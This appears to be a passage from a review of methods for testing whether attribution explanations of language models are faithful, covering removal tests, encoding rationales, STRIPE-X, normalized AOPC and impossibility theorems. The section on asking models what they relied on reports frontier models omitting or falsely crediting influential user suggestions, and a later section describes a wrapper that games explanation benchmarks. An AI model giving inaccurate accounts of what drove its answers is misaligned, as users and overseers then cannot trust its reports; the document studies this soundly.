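Trinh and colleagues controlled what models knew by training them on one collection of cybersecurity documents and withholding another. Each question came with three passages from each collection. The researchers applied ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods to the models before and after training. The three methods that rely on the answer's probability tended to give lower scores after training.

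The order of the passages also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks, where 1 means the same order. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33, so the least consistent methods were hardly better than chance. Training a copy of each model on unrelated documents would show how much of this instability comes from the new knowledge.

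Trinh and colleagues regard these changes as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its credit even if the model has learned the same fact. *ContextCite* says instead that if a model answers from what it learned in training, a correct attribution should credit no part of the context. I think this is right for explaining what caused the answer. But someone who wants to verify the answer still needs the supporting passage, and a low score could lead them to discard it.

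A low score also doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal numbers whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When either would have been enough, the classifiers attributed the answer to the context in 87.1 per cent of cases. If the classifiers are right, models often use a text they didn't need, and a necessity test would miss this. But the classifiers aren't fully reliable, because they did worse when the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated text.

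In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) also look inside the model, because an answer that agrees with a document could have come from the document or from the model's training. Their method detects signs that a model was trained on a text, but they don't claim that it can identify the source of an individual answer.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could identify passages a model already knew. They assumed that the model already knew a relevant passage if its score was low. The best result was 52 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50. That is a poor result, but the labels only recorded which documents a model had trained on, and a model may still use a familiar passage when it answers.

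Another approach tests whether a model stops answering when the evidence is missing. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one context that contains the necessary information and one that doesn't. The model should answer in the first case and decline in the second. A correct answer without the evidence may come from memory, but an ordinary accuracy test would count it as a success.

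### Asking models what they relied on

A user can also ask the model what its answer depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) show in *Did the Model Use That?* that the removal test can check the reply. In their main test, a user asks a question and suggests an answer. The model answers and adds a line stating what it relied on.

If the model gives the suggested answer, the researchers ask the same question four more times without the suggestion. They call the suggestion influential if the model gives that answer at most once, and non-influential if it gives it at least three times. If the model gives that answer exactly twice, they discard the case. They also call a suggestion non-influential if the model didn't follow it. Failing to mention an influential suggestion is an omission, and crediting a non-influential one is a false attribution.

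Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models. Nine mentioned only 1 to 31 per cent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini mentioned 71 per cent, but it also mentioned 65 per cent of the non-influential ones. GPT-5.5 mentioned 55 per cent of the influential suggestions and 23 per cent of the non-influential ones. Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential suggestions a model mentions and the share of non-influential ones it leaves out. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with (55 + 77) / 2, or 66 per cent. The lowest score was 50 per cent, which a model would also get by always writing "none".

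The researchers then trained four smaller open models with a method called CREDIT. They took each model's own responses and replaced only the final line with a correct one, based on the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 49–80 per cent to 85–90 per cent. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning gave 74 per cent accuracy in the reasoning, but accuracy in the final line stayed at 50 per cent.

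Simply crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 76 and 89 per cent on this test, because models seldom reach a wrong suggested answer on their own. This rule can't distinguish between cases where the answer and suggestion agree, so those cases provide better evidence. On them, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49 to 77 per cent.

These figures are harder to interpret when a model can answer from memory. A suggestion counts as non-influential if the model would have given the same answer without it, even if the suggestion made the model more confident. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this. Of the 50 false attributions they examined, 48 credited information that the model didn't need, but some of these might still accurately describe what the model used.

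The questions also have a single short answer, so the results don't show how well a model could report the sources of a long one. Even with short answers, the trained models had trouble when two pieces of information conflicted. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models credited it in only 8 to 9 per cent of cases. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model without each piece of information instead of relying on its statement alone.

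## Can an explanation pass these tests and still mislead?

A method that searches for a sufficient rationale will pass a sufficiency test whatever words it finds, so Vafa and colleagues judged their rationales in other ways.

Removal methods have the same problem with necessity tests. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* scores each prompt token by how much less likely the response becomes when that token could have been anything in the vocabulary. The paper lists as an advantage that the method checks its explanations while computing them. The score may measure this drop in likelihood accurately, but a test that hides one token at a time would only repeat the measurement.

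An independent test has to use inputs that played no part in building the explanation, so that the explanation can fail. For example, if the rationale is "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", the other words should hardly matter. A researcher could replace the other words and give GPT-2 "Our Supreme Court in March dismissed another challenge to the". If GPT-2 still predicts "constitutionality" after most such changes, the rationale has passed a test that was not part of the search. Removing the rationale or adding a distractor also provides a test independent of the search, although short rationales have an advantage with distractors.

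### Explanations that encode the answer

A rationale can reveal the model's prediction just by which words it keeps, as the marked comma signalled "the". Suppose a method keeps only the first word of a film review when the model predicts a positive label, and only the last word when it predicts a negative one. From "The ending moved everyone in the cinema", it would keep either "The" or "cinema". A network trained on thousands of these rationales, with each word in its original position, could learn the rule and recover every prediction, even though the words contain no opinion about the film. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) calls this encoding.

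Such a code is a danger in tests that train a second model on the rationales, and in methods that train one network to choose the words and another to predict from them, as Lei and colleagues did with beer reviews. The original model can't use the code, because it never learned the rule.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) applied one such method, L2X, to images of handwritten digits and allowed it to keep only one pixel per image. Its second network still identified 96.0 per cent of the digits. The network that chose the pixel had evidently recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

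To detect this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model, EVAL-X, to identify digits from random selections of pixels. EVAL-X wasn't trained on L2X's selections, so it couldn't learn the code. It identified 11.4 per cent of the digits from L2X's pixels, about the same as guessing. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections. It kept more pixels than L2X, and from those pixels its own predictor identified 93.8 per cent of the digits and EVAL-X identified 86.7 per cent.

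The figure of 11.4 per cent may be too low, because EVAL-X kept each pixel with a probability of one half during training and so almost never saw an image with only one pixel kept. But no single pixel could plausibly identify a digit 96 per cent of the time, so L2X was almost certainly encoding the digit in its choice of pixel.

### Rationales that leave out the deciding words

Encoding can also happen when every marked word is relevant. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 invented reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. Some ended with "that is it" and others with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Llama had to predict the sentiment and select all the words it had relied on.

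One review described a resplendent day and a hollow film. When it ended with "that is it", Llama selected only "hollow" as its explanation. When the ending swapped the two adjectives, Llama selected only "resplendent". In both cases, the selected word is enough to guess the sentiment. But Llama must have used the ending to choose the right adjective, and the explanation leaves the ending out. This happened in over 70 per cent of the reviews.

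Puli and colleagues analyse the same structure with three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If *c* is 1, the label copies *a* with 90 per cent reliability. If *c* is 0, it copies *b* with the same reliability. Suppose an explanation marks only the input that the label copies. When it marks *a* and *a* is 1, the label is 1 with a probability of 0.90. But if we know only that *a* is 1, the probability is 0.70, because half of the time the label copies *b* instead:

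0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The difference comes from the choice of *a*, which reveals that *c* is 1. Puli and colleagues define an explanation as encoding if knowing which inputs it marked helps predict the label even when we already know those inputs' values.

A removal test doesn't detect this, even if the researcher trains a new model on the remaining inputs. Once the copied input is removed, the other two contain no information about the label, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it omits *c*. *Don't be fooled* (2023) adds that a retrained model can learn the label from the positions of the removed inputs.

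EVAL-X does better, but still not well enough. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so 0 is perfect and −0.69 is no better than tossing a coin. Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts from this score a penalty for any information about the label that comes from the choice of inputs. The table gives both scores for the example, using the penalty weight of 20 from their experiments.

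| Inputs marked | EVAL-X | Penalty | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and the input that the label copies | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always *a* | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Only the input that the label copies | −0.44 | 2.04 | −2.48 |

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X both rank the complete explanation highest. But if an explanation may mark only one input, EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation highest and STRIPE-X ranks it lowest. Llama's explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the −0.69 that an uninformative explanation that doesn't encode would get. REAL-X also failed this test, marking only the copied input in at least 80 per cent of simulated cases when Puli and colleagues limited it to one input.

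STRIPE-X has its own weakness, because it ranks "always *c*" above an explanation that at least shows a relevant value. It also needs trained models to estimate the probabilities, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates can lead to wrong results.

Greedy rationalization could encode in a similar way. In another of Puli and colleagues' examples, a review reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A good model would base its negative prediction on "not great". But "terrible" on its own is stronger evidence of a negative review, so a search for the word that best supports the prediction would add "terrible" and stop. The rationale would be sufficient but would omit the words the model used. A removal test would probably reveal the mistake, because the model should still predict a negative review without "terrible".

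### Raising scores without better explanations

Researchers can also raise the scores by changing the model without changing the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, named after the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, does this by adding a wrapper to an ordinary text classifier. The wrapper detects whether an input is a complete text, only the marked words, or the text without them.

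The wrapper returns the original classifier's prediction for a complete text. It gives the original label a probability of 1 when the input contains only the marked words, and 0 when those words are missing. Predictions and explanations for ordinary texts therefore stay the same, but on film reviews the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

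A researcher who trains a model to do well on these scores could unintentionally produce a milder version of this wrapper, because texts with missing words are easy to recognise. The model could learn to lower its confidence whenever words are missing, without relying more heavily on the marked words in complete texts.

The paper also fools EVAL-X with explanations that use nothing from the model except its predicted label. For a positive prediction, each explanation lists the words in the review that are most typical of positive reviews in the training data. Any model that predicted the same label would get the same explanation, so it can't describe how a particular model works. Yet EVAL-X was right 83.7 per cent of the time with ten words per review and 92.4 per cent with a hundred, compared with 92.5 per cent for the original model.

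This doesn't contradict the proof by Puli and colleagues that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, because the proof is about the average log-probability and the experiment measured accuracy. Accuracy is easier to exploit because the correct label only has to rank first, whatever its probability.

### Comparing scores across models

Even without any manipulation, a score that is excellent for one model can be poor for another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Each weight is exactly what its input contributes, so the weights are perfectly faithful explanations.

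Edin and colleagues measure comprehensiveness by removing the inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, and averaging the total fall after each removal:

even weights: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75

uneven weights: (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.90

The second model gets the higher score only because it depends more on a single input. It also does better on sufficiency (0.35 against 0.50, where lower is better), which is measured by removing the least important inputs first.

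Real classifiers differ even more. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and mediocre for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compared such scores across models, and they suspect that measures based on changed predictions have the same problem.

Their solution is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could achieve for a given model and text, and rescale the result:

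normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both sets of weights above then correctly get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Trying every ordering is possible only for very short texts, so longer ones require an approximate search. This search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens with a model of 110 million parameters.

Normalising changed the order of the models much more than the order of the attribution methods within a model. Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after normalising with Kendall's correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For comprehensiveness on five datasets, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.93 for models and between 0.81 and 0.99 for attribution methods. Sufficiency followed the same pattern on every dataset except SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI,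 normalising changed the order of the methods but not the order of the models.

Vafa and colleagues' comparisons of greedy search, gradients and attention mostly avoid this problem, because all the methods explained the same model. But we would need normalised scores to compare how faithful explanations are across language models. Even normalised scores have a limit, since the highest-scoring ordering would get a perfect result if someone presented it as an explanation.

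### Can the measures recognise random explanations?

Despite these problems, sufficiency and comprehensiveness do better than most of the alternatives. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) begins with a case where two measures contradict each other. It compares four methods for explaining a classifier's positive rating of "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME last and deletion of single words first, while a measure of how many words must be removed before the label changes gave the opposite result.

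To decide which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues generated 8,000 pairs of explanations for each classifier and dataset. In each pair, one explanation came from an attribution method (LIME, word deletion, gradients or integrated gradients) and the other gave every word a random score. They defined a measure's diagnosticity as the share of pairs in which it scored the real explanation better than the random one. The table shows averages over three datasets for BERT, a transformer, and for a convolutional network, an older design that reads short stretches of words.

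| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with the probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with the probability as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
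| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come first and second for both classifiers. Their lead over the correlation measure in third place is tiny, and their bigger advantage is speed. The measure in the last row scores low because removing one word seldom changes the label, so most pairs tie, and a tie doesn't count as a success. Its low score doesn't mean that it rates random explanations higher.

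A measure that is right about 75 per cent of the time is a poor guide to a single explanation, but it can be reliable over many texts. If its errors were independent, it would almost certainly rate the real explanation as better on most of a hundred texts.

Real explanations are easy to tell from random scores, though, so the experiment doesn't show that these measures can rank two reasonable methods correctly. Chan and colleagues also had to assume that the real explanations were more faithful than the random ones. The measures may favour LIME and word deletion because these methods, like the measures, work by removing words.

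Later results were less favourable. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found an average diagnosticity of 39 per cent for a rescaled version of comprehensiveness and 35 per cent for sufficiency. The soft versions of the two scores reached 53 and 46 per cent. Ties may explain some of the low figures, but the figures still make it hard to assume that the result from Chan and colleagues holds for other models and other versions of the scores.

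A better check would use explanations that are known to be right or wrong. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) moves in this direction by editing models so that the researchers control the facts behind an answer. It studies explanations written in ordinary language. For example, a faithful explanation of why Rihanna isn't a researcher would mention that she is a singer.

### When several rationales are equally short

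A prediction with interchangeable cues has several rationales tied for shortest. Suppose a model reads "In Madrid, Spain, the waiter brought the bill and I paid forty" and predicts "euros". Suppose also that it needs one word that indicates the country, such as "Madrid" or "Spain", and one that indicates a payment. The last word, "forty", is always in the rationale.

| Rationale, besides "forty" | Probability of "euros" |
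|---|---|
| "Madrid", "bill" | 0.61 |
| "Madrid", "paid" | 0.64 |
| "Spain", "bill" | 0.62 |
| "Spain", "paid" | 0.65 |

All four rationales are sufficient and equally short. A search might return "Spain" and "paid" over the other three because of a difference of 0.01. The number of shortest rationales doubles with each necessary piece of information that the text gives twice, so a prediction that needs ten such pieces has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them.

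Greedy rationalization returns only one rationale, which isn't enough for a company looking for bias. If a model could reject a job application because of either an employment gap or the applicant's surname, a rationale that shows only the gap wouldn't reveal the bias based on surname.

One remedy is to block each chosen word in turn and search again. In the example, blocking "Spain" would lead to a rationale with "Madrid", and blocking "paid" would lead to one with "bill". For a rationale of seven tokens, one of them fixed, this takes six more searches. It won't find every alternative, but it will show which chosen words have a substitute.

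### Do the shortest rationales help people?

Researchers often prefer short rationales because they expect them to be easier for people to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested this with 100 film reviews that a model had classified correctly. They trained models to select between 10 and 50 per cent of each review, and asked people to guess the predicted label from the selected words alone. For comparison, other participants saw random words from the same reviews. No participant saw the same review twice.

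When shown 10 per cent of the text, people guessed correctly 61 per cent of the time from the rationales and 63 per cent from the random words. They made about 5,800 guesses in total, or roughly 580 for each combination of length and type of selection. The standard error of the difference is therefore almost 3 percentage points, so the rationales gave no clear advantage over random words, but we can't conclude that they were worse.

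Longer rationales did help. When rationales contained 40 per cent of the text, people's F1 scores were 0.80 for negative reviews and 0.81 for positive ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for random words. Beyond that length, accuracy began to level off.

The experiment covered only film reviews and one kind of model, and it measured how useful the rationales were to people, not whether they were faithful. A model may be able to make a prediction from a few scattered words when a person can't. Showing the rationale within the full text would give the reader the missing context, but then it would be hard to tell whether the reader had learned anything from the rationale.

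### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline, such as a blank input. A linear method's scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. The theorems also require a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide.

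An invented example with one input shows how completeness can cause problems. Two models estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, using only the applicant's income in thousands.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50 (the applicant) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Any complete method must give income a score of 0.60 for both models, because no other input can account for any of the difference. But a small rise in income helps the applicant under Model A and hurts them under Model B. Someone who knows only the score can only guess whether a rise would help or hurt. Running the model once with an income of 55 gives the answer.

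Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once people define exactly what they want to know, repeated runs of the model can answer the question better than many complex attribution methods. Their theorems show that complete and linear methods can fail, not that they fail on every model. The theorems also don't cover greedy rationalization, which returns a set of tokens without scores, or raw attention weights, which don't add up to a change in the output.

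Sufficiency and necessity tests run the model repeatedly, so the theorems don't undermine them. But each run shows the effect of only one particular change. If we remove "Madrid" and the model still predicts "euros", we don't know what it would predict if the text said "London" instead, and we couldn't work that out from a high SHAP score for "Madrid" either.
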